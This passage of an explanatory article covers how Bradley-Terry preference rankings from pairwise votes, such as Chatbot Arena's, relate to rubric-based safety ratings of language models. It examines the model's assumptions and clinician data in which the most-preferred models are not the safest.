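# Combining pairwise preference rankings with rubric-based safety ratings for language models

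## Preference votes, safety ratings and why they are combined

A preference ranking orders language models by votes. People see two answers to the same question and pick the one they like better, and a statistical procedure turns many thousands of these picks into one score per model. For a safety rating, a person reads one answer and marks it against a written criterion, such as whether following the answer could hurt someone. Combining the two means adjusting the vote-based ranking so that it also reflects the safety ratings.

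Evaluators combine preference votes with safety ratings because the two can disagree. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected both from clinicians. The clinicians marked a clinically meaningful failure in 18.0% of their harmlessness ratings for the most preferred model, against 7.2% for the model ranked just below it, though the models were not all tested on the same cases.

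### From votes to scores

The best-known source of votes is Chatbot Arena, a free public website that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*. It collects votes through blinded pairwise comparisons. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which stops voters from rewarding a familiar brand. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

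A plain win percentage would be a poor basis for a ranking, because models meet different opponents. In the arena's early data GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its contests with an older GPT-4 and 90% of those with the much smaller Mistral 7B, so its overall percentage depended on how often it met each. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for the opposition. It gives each language model i a single number θᵢ, its Bradley-Terry score, and links the scores to the votes by one formula:

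P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Rearranging the formula gives θᵢ − θⱼ = ln(P / (1 − P)), so the gap between two scores is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. If voters prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and A's score is ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405 higher than B's.

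Public leaderboards usually report scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and gives larger numbers. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated model. One unit of log-odds is therefore 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, and the gap of 0.405 is about 70 points.

| Stronger model's win rate | Gap in log-odds | Gap in Elo-style points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
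| 55% | 0.201 | 35 |
| 60% | 0.405 | 70 |
| 75% | 1.099 | 191 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 382 |

These gaps can look larger than they are. *Arena-Rank*, the ranking software from LMArena, the company that now runs the arena, includes a sample leaderboard where Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 1061. Eight models rank between them, but a gap of 63 Elo-style points means a win rate of only 59% for Pro against Flash. The software also gives a 95% interval for each score (1118 to 1131 for Gemini 2.5 Pro), since another sample of votes would produce slightly different scores.

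Analysts cannot observe the scores directly, so they estimate them by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. They do this by maximising the sum of ln P(winner preferred to loser) over all votes.

*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) analyses a taste test small enough to follow by hand. Tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of one product. Version 1 won 66 of its 251 comparisons, version 2 won 205 of 261, version 3 won 56 of 117 and version 4 won 45 of 115. The calculation estimates each version's strength, exp(θ), rescaled so that the four strengths add up to one. Every version starts at 0.25. To update a version's strength, one divides its number of meetings with each opponent by the sum of the two strengths, adds up the results, and divides the version's wins by that total. After updating all four, one rescales them and repeats the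 calculation with the new strengths. One round gives 0.14, 0.41, 0.25 and 0.20. After about ten rounds the strengths settle at 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14.

At that point the fitted scores reproduce each version's total wins. For version 1, they predict 24.1 wins against version 2, 17.3 against version 3 and 24.5 against version 4, which add up to its actual 66 after rounding. Although no taster compared versions 3 and 4, the scores imply that 62% of tasters would prefer version 3. This inference is only as good as the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions.

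This iteration goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), it always converges but can be slow, and a close variant may converge with less computation. For the arena, Chiang and colleagues maximise the same quantity but give less weight to votes on pairs that the site shows often, so that these pairs do not dominate the scores.

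Maximum likelihood cannot give a finite score to a model that wins every vote. Raising the model's score always makes the votes more probable, so the estimate goes to infinity (*Models for Paired Comparison Data*, 2012). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, state the condition that prevents this: for every split of the models into two groups, each group must contain a model that has beaten a member of the other group at least once.

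Only differences between scores have meaning, so no particular score means that a model is acceptable. Adding 5 to every θ leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so whoever publishes the scores has to fix a zero by convention. Bradley makes the strengths add up to one, while Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to 0.

### Where paired comparison comes from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that can't be measured directly, such as the excellence of handwriting or of a child's drawing. He started from the fact that people who compare the same two specimens on different occasions sometimes change their choice. He used the proportion of times each specimen wins to measure how far apart the two lie on a scale, and noted that the scale's origin is arbitrary. He converted proportions to distances with the normal curve, while Bradley-Terry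 uses the logistic curve. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually give very similar fits in practice.

Zermelo developed the logistic version for chess at about the same time. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the model is named after them. Bradley became interested through taste testing, and he recommends paired comparison for experiments in which "no natural measuring scale is available". In one of the 1952 examples, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge chose diet 1 in one of ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. When the two judges' choices are pooled, the diets look nearly alike, with 8, 12 and 10 wins out of 20 comparisons each. A fitted score describes the raters as a group, even when no single rater holds the average opinion.

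A public arena for language models opened in April 2023, and on 3 May Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published its first results in *Chatbot Arena* as a leaderboard of Elo ratings. In December, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the group then running the site, announced a switch from online Elo, which adjusts ratings as each vote arrives, to a Bradley-Terry fit. The site had over 130,000 votes by then, and the new method gave much more stable ratings. LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025) reports that more than 400 models had been evaluated by April 2025.

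### What a rubric is

Bradley's advice was for cases without a natural measuring scale. A rubric is an attempt to write one. This scoring guide names the criteria, sets a scale for each, and describes what the points on the scale mean. The rater compares one answer with these descriptions, called anchors, and gives it a number that does not depend on which other answer is on the screen.

Elhassan and colleagues had clinicians rate answers on several criteria. The two that matter most for safety are harmlessness (the answer avoids dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (its facts are right and agree with current clinical guidelines). Each is scored from −2 to +2.

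| Rating | Anchor, in short | Counts as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Severe failure: dangerous or materially misleading | Yes |
| −1 | Notable issues: could mislead, or leaves out key constraints | Yes |
| 0 | Mixed, or adequate only in some contexts | No |
| +1 | Generally good, with minor issues | No |
| +2 | Strong | No |

The failure rate is the share of a model's ratings at or below −1. It is worth reporting alongside the mean because good answers can offset dangerous ones in the mean. For example, a model with eighty answers rated +2 and twenty rated −2 has a seemingly good mean of +1.2 but a failure rate of 20%.

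Rubric scores also depend on who gives them. Two raters can read the same anchor and apply it differently, and a harsh rater lowers the scores of every model he or she rates. Chiang and colleagues chose votes over scores because they thought it too hard to set a consistent grading rubric for so many users. Using trained raters reduces the problem but does not remove it. The clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* agreed moderately well about harmlessness and less well about accuracy.

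### Relative and absolute judgement

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol a small child can take, and two answers both give a dose that would damage the child's liver, one in a neat table and the other in a muddled paragraph. A voter who has to choose will probably choose the table. The Bradley-Terry fit counts that vote as a win, just as it would if both doses were correct, whereas the rubric gives both answers −2.

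A whole leaderboard of safe models can receive the same scores as a leaderboard of dangerous ones. If ten models give only safe answers, ten others give only dangerous ones, and voters split in the same proportions within each group, the two sets of scores will be identical because the fit uses only the votes. More votes narrow the intervals around the scores but do not solve this problem. Votes alone therefore cannot establish that any model is safe, including the top-ranked one.

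The arena's "both are bad" button records an absolute judgement, but the Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent it. Counting such a vote as a tie pulls the two models' scores towards each other, just as it would if both answers were excellent. To use the verdict, the analyst has to store it separately, which amounts to a crude rubric with a single criterion.

Preference votes capture differences that safety ratings alone can miss. A five-point scale is coarse, so two answers can both earn +1 even though nearly every reader prefers the same one, perhaps because it is clearer or more complete. A criterion such as harmlessness also covers only part of what a user needs. An answer that declines to help may contain no dangerous recommendation and still be useless to the person who asked.

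There is a serious case for reporting preference and safety separately. *The Measurement of Psychological Value* (Thurstone, 1929) postulates that a measurement describes only one attribute of an object. On that principle, a leaderboard should have a preference column and a safety column but no total. Elhassan and colleagues also ask evaluators to separate preference from safety and to report failure rates directly, but they build a combined ranking as well. The two positions are compatible because a hospital that wants one system has to choose one, however many columns the leaderboard has. Without a written rule for weighing preference against safety, the hospital will weigh them informally, and no one else will be able to check how it did so.

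### Four places where safety can enter

The raw ranking orders models by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the votes as cast. An adjusted ranking also reflects safety ratings. An analyst or a developer can bring in the ratings at several points between the vote and the published ranking.

Safety ratings can be combined with preference votes as early as the vote itself, using an override, which is a rule that replaces a vote when the safety ratings conflict with it. Elhassan and colleagues reverse the vote whenever the clinician rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then use the same formula to refit the scores to the changed votes.

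An analyst can also keep the votes unchanged and extend the Bradley-Terry model fitted to them. LMArena's style-controlled leaderboards already do this by adding features of the answers' presentation to the formula, so that a language model's score depends less on how its answers look. The analyst can add safety ratings to the formula in the same way, or fit votes and ratings jointly as two kinds of evidence about each language model.

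Safety can enter even earlier, in the training objective. Developers also use preference votes to train language models, adjusting a model until its answers win more often. Elhassan and colleagues warn that if voters reward polish, this training may make answers more persuasive without making them more reliable. A developer who collects a separate safety signal can train the model on both the votes and that signal, which changes how the model behaves.

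The remaining option is to combine the two in the final score. The analyst leaves the Bradley-Terry fit unchanged and adds to each model's score its mean safety rating multiplied by a safety weight, which is the amount of preference score that one unit of safety is worth. With a safety weight of 0.5, a model that trails a rival by 0.405 in preference score, because it loses 60% of their votes, draws level if its mean safety rating is 0.81 points higher. Someone has to choose the weight, because neither the votes nor the ratings determine it.

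## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

The Bradley-Terry formula takes two numbers, the scores of the two language models being compared. It has no term for the prompt, the voter, the other models on the leaderboard or the possibility of a tie. Each omission is an assumption. Some of these assumptions fail with little effect on a leaderboard, but others, when they fail, let a model rank high despite giving dangerous answers.

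### One score per model

If each language model has a single score, the log-odds of A beating C must equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, each contest has odds of 1.5, so A must beat C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69% of the time. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that scores that reproduce every win rate exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

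Near-copies tend to break this rule. Two versions of one model answer most prompts similarly, so voters compare the few details that differ, and the better version wins more consistently than its general appeal would suggest. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 1.8 million arena votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024 in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 untied contests against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%.

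They measured the effect across the whole leaderboard by multiplying the score gap between two models by a factor k, which depends on how closely the models are related and equals 1 for unrelated models. The best-fitting k was 1.37 for two versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for two sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. At k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. A much smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction.

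Adding k to the fit hardly changes the leaderboard order. No model moved by more than 8 Elo points or three places, because about 89% of the votes compare unrelated models. Plain scores are less reliable for the gaps between related models, putting their log-odds about 9% too close to even on votes not used in the fit. This error affects trade-offs between preference and safety. In the earlier example with a safety weight of 0.5, if the rival were a newer version of the same model and the true gap were 9% larger, the trailing model would need a safety advantage of 0.88 points instead of 0.81. A developer choosing between an old version and a new one can avoid the problem by collecting direct votes between the two. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 such votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points.

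### Transitivity

A ranking makes sense only if preferences are not cyclical. Individual votes vary, so this requirement must apply to probabilities, and it has weaker and stronger versions. Weak stochastic transitivity means that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires A's win rate over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates. Bradley-Terry is stricter and requires every win rate to be an increasing function of the difference between the two items' scores. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) calls this linear stochastic transitivity.

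Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, with 100 votes on each pair. Every model wins 60 votes against one opponent and 40 against the other, so each has 100 wins out of 200. The fitted scores reproduce each model's total wins, so all three scores are equal and the formula predicts 50% for every pair, even though every pair split 60–40. A million more votes in the same proportions would give the same equal scores with very narrow intervals.

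Cycles can arise when voters decide different pairs on different grounds. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes how to create them artificially by taking three answers rated on several criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, and deciding each pair on a different criterion. In an arena, model A might beat model B because B's answers contain an obvious danger, B might beat C because B is more complete, and C might beat A because C is easier to read. The scores would not show that B lost to A because of a danger.

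Real votes contain some cycles. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists three early arena models that violate even weak transitivity: RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy. This could be sampling noise among closely matched models. Xu, Tan and colleagues had language models judge arena conversations in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026). The 95% intervals of the three models overlapped in a plain Bradley-Terry fit, but those of ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy no longer did when the fit weighted judges by their estimated reliability. In a separate test of human arena votes, Xing found a cyclic component larger than sampling noise would explain. Language models acting as judges also produce cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, the rate of transitivity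 violations was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

A model can represent cycles by giving each competitor several numbers instead of one, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) does for answers. Bakshi and colleagues tried such a model on arena votes, with four extra parameters per language model. It improved the prediction of unseen votes by about 0.02% at best, and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs it had never seen. Cycles therefore seem to be a small part of what is wrong with an arena leaderboard.

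### Odds that ignore the other models

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing A over B should not depend on what other options are available. In the usual counterexample, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Luce's rule keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one, so each of the three options should attract a third of the commuters. In reality, half of the commuters will keep driving and the other half will split between the buses.

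Arena votes cannot test this rule because an arena shows only two answers at a time. Bakshi and colleagues instead had four language models choose from menus of three answers, which eight inexpensive models had written for 200 arena prompts. Some menus contained an answer, a near-copy of it, and a third, dissimilar answer. In the comparison menus, an unrelated answer of similar strength replaced the near-copy. The near-copy drew votes mostly from the answer it resembled, which raised the third answer's odds against that answer by about 10%. When the researchers compared choices within single prompts, however, the increase fell to about 3%, and its interval included zero. Much of the effect may come from related models doing well and badly on the same prompts. Among human raters, the evidence was clear for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

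The more practical worry for a ranking built from pairs is that a third model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose A gives the safest answers, but voters seldom notice. B and C are about equally unsafe, and B's answers are much better formatted. With 100 votes on each pair, the results might look like this:

| Contest | Votes for first | Votes for second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 52 | 48 |
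| A against C | 55 | 45 |
| B against C | 75 | 25 |

A beats both B and C head-to-head, but Bradley-Terry ranks B first. When every pair is compared equally often, it ranks models by total wins, and B has 123 to A's 107. Removing C from the leaderboard puts A ahead of B, even though no votes between A and B have changed.

Xing constructs a similar reversal and attributes it to voters' limited attention. A vote can be close because the answers are about equally good, or because few voters notice a large difference between them. The Bradley-Terry model infers a small gap in both cases. This mistake is especially likely with safety, since an answer with a wrong dose looks much like one with the right dose.

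Limited attention does not fully explain arena votes. If it did, voters should be less decisive about pairs that are hard to tell apart, but Bakshi and colleagues found them more decisive about near-copies. They also found that similarity of wording and formatting predicted decisiveness better than similarity of meaning did. Both findings could be right if voters easily spot small differences between matching answers but still miss an error that takes medical knowledge to recognise.

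### Interchangeable judges

Because the formula has no term for the voter, any two people who see the same pair of models must have the same probability of preferring the first. People (and language models used as judges) can depart from this because some are better at telling good answers from bad ones. Xu and colleagues give each judge k a reliability γₖ, which multiplies the score gap:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

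When a judge's reliability γ is 1, this is ordinary Bradley-Terry. If two models' scores differ by 0.405, a judge with γ = 2 picks the stronger model 69% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.25 picks it 52.5% of the time. The fit estimates scores and reliabilities together from the votes, without any correct answers.

In the simulations, ignoring differences between judges made the 95% intervals less reliable as votes accumulated, because the estimated scores stayed biased while the intervals narrowed around them. Intervals that accounted for these differences contained the true scores about 95% of the time throughout.

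On early arena conversations with ten language models as judges, the method moved GPT-4 from third place to first and raised the rank correlation with a ranking from human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. But GPT-4's lead was small, with a score of 0.728 to Claude-v1's 0.725 and intervals about 0.43 wide. Still, the choice of judge can matter a great deal. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, point to Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark on which Gemini-2.5 placed second with one judge, with a win rate of 79.0%, and eighth with another, with a win rate of 49.1%.

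A reliability weight can make a ranking worse for safety. The formula has only one scale of quality, and γ measures how closely a judge's choices follow it. If nine raters vote on clarity and a tenth, a pharmacist, votes on whether the dose is correct, the pharmacist's choices will look nearly random on the scale that the other nine determine. The pharmacist's estimated γ will then be low, which discounts the only votes that reflect safety. The method therefore works best for judges who apply the same standard with different degrees of care.

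Judges can also want different things. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a down to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In another, opinions are more mixed and everyone's favorite is a, b or c. In both populations, 60% of users prefer the alphabetically earlier model in each pair, so Bradley-Terry produces the same ranking, from a down to f. The top three models therefore include every user's favorite in the second population, but 40% of users in the first prefer d, e and f to all three.

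They detect such cases with a criterion called local stability. A leaderboard's top k models are locally stable if there is no outside model that more than 1/k of users prefer to every model in the group. The first population violates this at k = 3, because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of a, b and c.

Haghtalab and colleagues then ran a simulation based on LMArena's 2025 votes. They took the top 20 models and created artificial users whose tastes clustered around the rankings in the 20 largest prompt categories. The Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability at k = 4 and k = 5 when users stayed close to their cluster's ranking, and only at k = 5 when they varied more. There were no violations with the most varied users. Two alternative ranking methods they designed were stable in every setting. Because the users were artificial, the simulation shows that violations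 are plausible on an arena but does not measure how many real users a leaderboard fails.

A locally stable ranking would help a large group that wants cautious answers, but it offers no guarantee to a small one. At k = 3, a group needs more than a third of the users to get the guarantee, and people who can recognise a dangerous drug interaction are a much smaller share of the public. The criterion also treats all tastes alike, so an equally large group that preferred recklessly confident answers would have the same claim to a place near the top.

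### A common mix of prompts

Bradley-Terry gives each language model one score, even if the model is good at writing code and bad at answering medical questions. The score reflects the model's average performance over whatever prompts people typed. One model's overall win rate against another is the average of its win rates on each type of prompt, weighted by that type's share of the prompts.

A model can lose every contest on dangerous prompts, such as questions about overdoses, and still rank above its rival. If 2% of prompts are dangerous and the model wins 55% of contests on the rest, its overall win rate is 0.98 × 55% + 0.02 × 0% = 53.9%. This gives it a lead of 27 Elo points, compared with 35 if there were no dangerous prompts.

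A model that wins 55% of ordinary contests and loses every contest on a dangerous prompt keeps its overall lead unless dangerous prompts exceed 9% of the total. If they make up 2%, a model needs to win only slightly more than 51% of ordinary contests to stay ahead. These figures assume that voters always recognise the danger. If voters pick the dangerous answer half the time, the first model's overall win rate with 2% dangerous prompts rises from 53.9% to 54.9%.

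There is good evidence that strength depends on the prompt. In the experiment with language-model judges, Bakshi and colleagues found that when one version of a model did well on a prompt, the other version tended to do well too (a correlation of 0.35, against 0.09 for unrelated models). Human votes sorted into 20 topics showed a similar pattern. These patterns would not appear if the models' relative strength were the same on every prompt.

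An analyst can fit a separate leaderboard for each kind of prompt. This is straightforward with the arena votes used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which are labeled by language and task. Haghtalab and colleagues also describe Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method whose scores vary with the prompt. For safety, someone would first have to identify the dangerous prompts, and labels such as "medicine" or "coding" are not enough to do that. A separate leaderboard for dangerous prompts would solve the problem of dilution, but it would still rank models by which responses voters preferred.

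### Independent votes

Maximum likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the votes together, which is correct only if the votes are independent, each with a probability set by the score gap. But one person can vote many times. The data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* do not identify voters, so an analyst cannot tell whether 200 votes came from 200 people or from one person who likes short answers. A single conversation can also produce several votes, because LMArena often draws a new pair of models for the next prompt.

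One way to check whether the votes are independent is to divide the scatter of the results around the fitted win rates by the scatter that independent votes would produce. The ratio should be about 1 if they are. Bakshi and colleagues found 1.71 in the votes up to August 2024 and 1.13 in those from 2025. At 1.71, 10,000 votes carry about as much information as 5,850 independent ones, and standard errors that assume independence should be 31% larger. Repeat voters may not be the only cause, because differences between prompts also add to the scatter.

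The usual way to account for correlated votes is to resample them in groups, such as all the votes from one voter, when computing confidence intervals. This doesn't change the scores, but it estimates their uncertainty more accurately. It matters most when data are scarce. If 2% of a thousand votes are on dangerous prompts, only 20 votes are relevant, and if four people cast five each, the evidence is closer to four independent votes than to 20.

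### No ties

Bradley-Terry has two outcomes, but voters often choose neither answer. Ameli and colleagues analysed 1,374,996 arena comparisons among 129 models and counted 20.4% as ties. The arena's usual solution is to count a tie as half a win for each model. Two older models from statistics give ties a probability of their own. In Rao and Kupper's version from 1967, a voter declares a tie when the difference he or she perceives falls below a threshold. Davidson's version from 1970 adds a third term to the odds. With strengths πᵢ = exp(θᵢ), the probability of a tie is

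P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

where the fit estimates ν from the share of ties. If ν = 0.5, equally strong models tie 20% of the time. If one is nine times as strong as the other, they tie 13% of the time.

Ameli and colleagues report that a single ν for all pairs gives errors above 10% on ties in arena votes with either model. They therefore let the tie parameter vary by pair, computing it from a few numbers for each language model, which reduced the errors in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude. They also added covariance by dividing each score gap by a spread specific to the pair. If the strengths of two language models fluctuate together, their spread is small and the votes between them are more decisive, as they are for near-copies.

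Across 12 variants of these models, the top-ranked chatbots' positions were more stable than those of lower-ranked ones. Adding covariance changed the order more than changing how ties were treated. When Bakshi and colleagues tested the covariance model on unseen votes, it predicted them barely better than plain scores did. That model must estimate which pairs need adjusting from votes alone, whereas their own correction gets this information from the chatbots' family trees.

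A tie may not mean that two competitors are equally strong. Both older models make ties most common between equal competitors, but Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found almost no such relation in 106,000 arena contests. Ties became slightly rarer only in the tenth of contests with the largest rating differences. They depended more on the prompt. Based on GPT-4.1's grades of 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on those with the most objective answers. Leaving ties out of the rating updates improved predictions by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system.

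A question about a drug dose has an objective answer, so two models will often give the same dose, and voters may well call a tie whether it is right or wrong. A better tie model predicts these votes more accurately but doesn't distinguish the two cases. The "both are bad" button could help, but *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* leaves those votes out of its analysis, so users' clearest complaints about both answers don't affect the ranking. The choice of which ties to count also affects other estimates. With Davidson's model, Bakshi and colleagues obtained a multiplier of 1.21 for versions of one model when they counted every tie, and 1.43 when they counted only plain ties.

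### What the extensions can and cannot repair

| Assumption | Extension | What it improves | What it leaves open about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per model | Multipliers for related models, or covariance | Odds between near-copies | Whether the better-liked version is safer |
| Transitivity | Several numbers per model | Representation of cycles | Why voters preferred each answer |
| Odds that ignore other models | Choice models that group near-copies | Predictions for larger menus | Dangers that voters overlook |
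| Interchangeable judges | A reliability for each judge, or a locally stable ranking | Accuracy of intervals, or representation of large groups | The judgement of a few experts |
| Common mix of prompts | Separate scores by type of prompt | Dilution of rare prompts | Whether the winner is acceptable |
| Independent votes | Resampling by voter | Width of intervals | Errors that all voters share |
| No ties | Tie probabilities | Prediction of ties | Whether both answers were good or both bad |

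All these methods still rely on people's choices between answers, so none of them can reflect a danger that every voter overlooks. Adding features such as answer length to the fit doesn't change this unless one of those features measures the danger.

The harder case is when voters notice a danger only some of the time. Xing writes the log-odds of a vote as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value that a careful evaluator would find, β is the attention that voters give it, and η is the effect of everything else, such as a familiar format. If η is zero, a serious difference of Δ = 2 that voters mostly miss (β = 0.1) gives log-odds of 0.2, and so does a trivial difference of Δ = 0.2 that they always see (β = 1). The better answer wins 55% of the votes in both cases, so the analyst can't tell them apart by collecting more votes.

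Even when the analyst knows how attentive voters are, inattention raises the number of votes needed to establish which answer is better. That number grows in proportion to 1/(β²Δ²), so a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times as many votes. If polish also favors the less safe answer, with η = −0.3, the log-odds in the example become −0.1 and the safer answer wins only 47.5% of the time. More votes would then make the analyst more confident in the wrong order. According to Xing, a method of oversight adds value only to the extent that it makes evaluators attend to the differences that matter. Asking a qualified rater to mark each answer for harm is a direct way to do that.

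## How often preference votes and safety ratings disagree

Measuring how often votes and safety ratings disagree requires collecting both from the same people for the same answers. Elhassan and colleagues did this with clinicians. The clinicians nearly always preferred whichever of two answers they rated as less harmful, but the models that won the most votes were not the ones with the fewest safety failures. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

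### How the clinicians voted and rated

The votes come from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform where clinicians test language models. A clinician compares two answers to a medical question without knowing which models wrote them, picks the better one and rates both on the rubric. By the August 2026 paper, at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries had cast 26,804 votes on answers from 13 models and given over 376,000 rubric ratings, or roughly seven for every answer in a vote. An earlier version of the study, *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, drew a similar conclusion from 18,685 votes.

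The 9,236 questions cover 76 medical specialties and have a median length of 46 words. About 42% describe a patient, and the others include direct questions about treatments or guidelines. The specialties chose which models to test, so the models were not all tested on the same questions. Models that can read images got many of the hardest questions, including electrocardiograms (ECGs).

The laboratory behind the study also builds clinical language models. Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) present part of this work in *Fully Open Meditron*. Four of them also wrote *Preferred, Not Safer*, which ranks a Meditron model tenth. Hiding the models' names limits the risk of bias, but this overlap is still a reason to want a replication by another group.

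### Preference and failure rates across models

The published results cover 12 of the 13 models:

| Model | Bradley-Terry score | Harmlessness failure rate | Accuracy failure rate | Tested on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
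| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS, also has the highest harmlessness failure rate. Clinicians barely preferred it to second-place Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the score gap of 0.09 corresponds to a win rate of 52%. If the two had been tested on the same cases, a hospital that chose GPT-OSS over Gemini would get a model that clinicians liked only slightly more, with two and a half times as many harmlessness failures.

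GPT-4o came last in the preference ranking. Based on the scores, GPT-OSS would beat it in 82% of contests, yet the two have almost the same mean harmlessness rating, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.83 for GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 70B has the highest mean, 1.19, but came second to last. A high preference rank does not imply poor safety, however, because DeepSeek-Chat came third and has the lowest harmlessness failure rate.

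Elhassan and colleagues report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failure. Read literally, this means that better-liked models fail less often, so votes would be a fairly good guide to safety, which contradicts the paper's title. The negative sign fits the title only if they correlated failure rates with rank numbers, where 1 is the most preferred model.

The table supports neither reading. Its 12 rows give a correlation of about −0.06 between Bradley-Terry scores and harmlessness failure rates, or +0.11 using rank numbers instead of scores. The missing thirteenth model can't account for the difference. Elhassan and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of −0.64, which compares only the order of the models. The 12 rows give a Spearman correlation of −0.06, and adding a model that was both the least preferred and the most often harmful would bring it only to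 −0.27.

A correlation near zero supports the paper's argument better than the published figure does, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only 12 models. The 95% interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.61 to 0.53, and leaving out one model gives estimates from −0.30 to 0.14, depending on the model. The data are compatible with no relation or a moderate one in either direction.

Another problem is that the models were not all tested on the same cases. All five models tested on images have accuracy failure rates above 26%, and none of the other seven exceeds 18.4%. On the ECG cases alone, the five failed between 35% and 53% of the time. Much of the difference in accuracy failure rates therefore reflects which models had to read ECGs. Among the seven models without image cases, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failure is +0.22, so preferred models did not tend to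 be safer in this group either.

The zeros for the two Llama models also need cautious interpretation. The 95% interval for Llama 3.3 70B's mean accuracy rating runs from 1.01 to 2.32, which extends beyond the scale's maximum of 2. The interval's width suggests that clinicians gave the model few accuracy ratings.

The paper's text also does not always match its results. Elhassan and colleagues write that some of the most preferred models have negative mean ratings for harmlessness and accuracy. In the table, no model has a negative mean for harmlessness, and only Qwen-VL Max, in ninth place, has one for accuracy (−0.09).

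### Disagreement within single votes

Comparing the two answers in one vote avoids the problem of unequal cases, because the same clinician rates both answers to the same question. Elhassan and colleagues could do this for the 5,168 votes, about a fifth of the total, that had all the ratings and text features their analysis needed.

They count a contradiction when the clinician gave the preferred answer a lower rating than the rejected one. This happened in 4.0% of votes for harmlessness and 2.1% for accuracy. They also count votes where the preferred answer had no advantage, meaning that its rating was lower or equal. The rates are much higher, at 46.0% for harmlessness and 39.0% for accuracy. Subtracting the contradictions gives the share of equal ratings:

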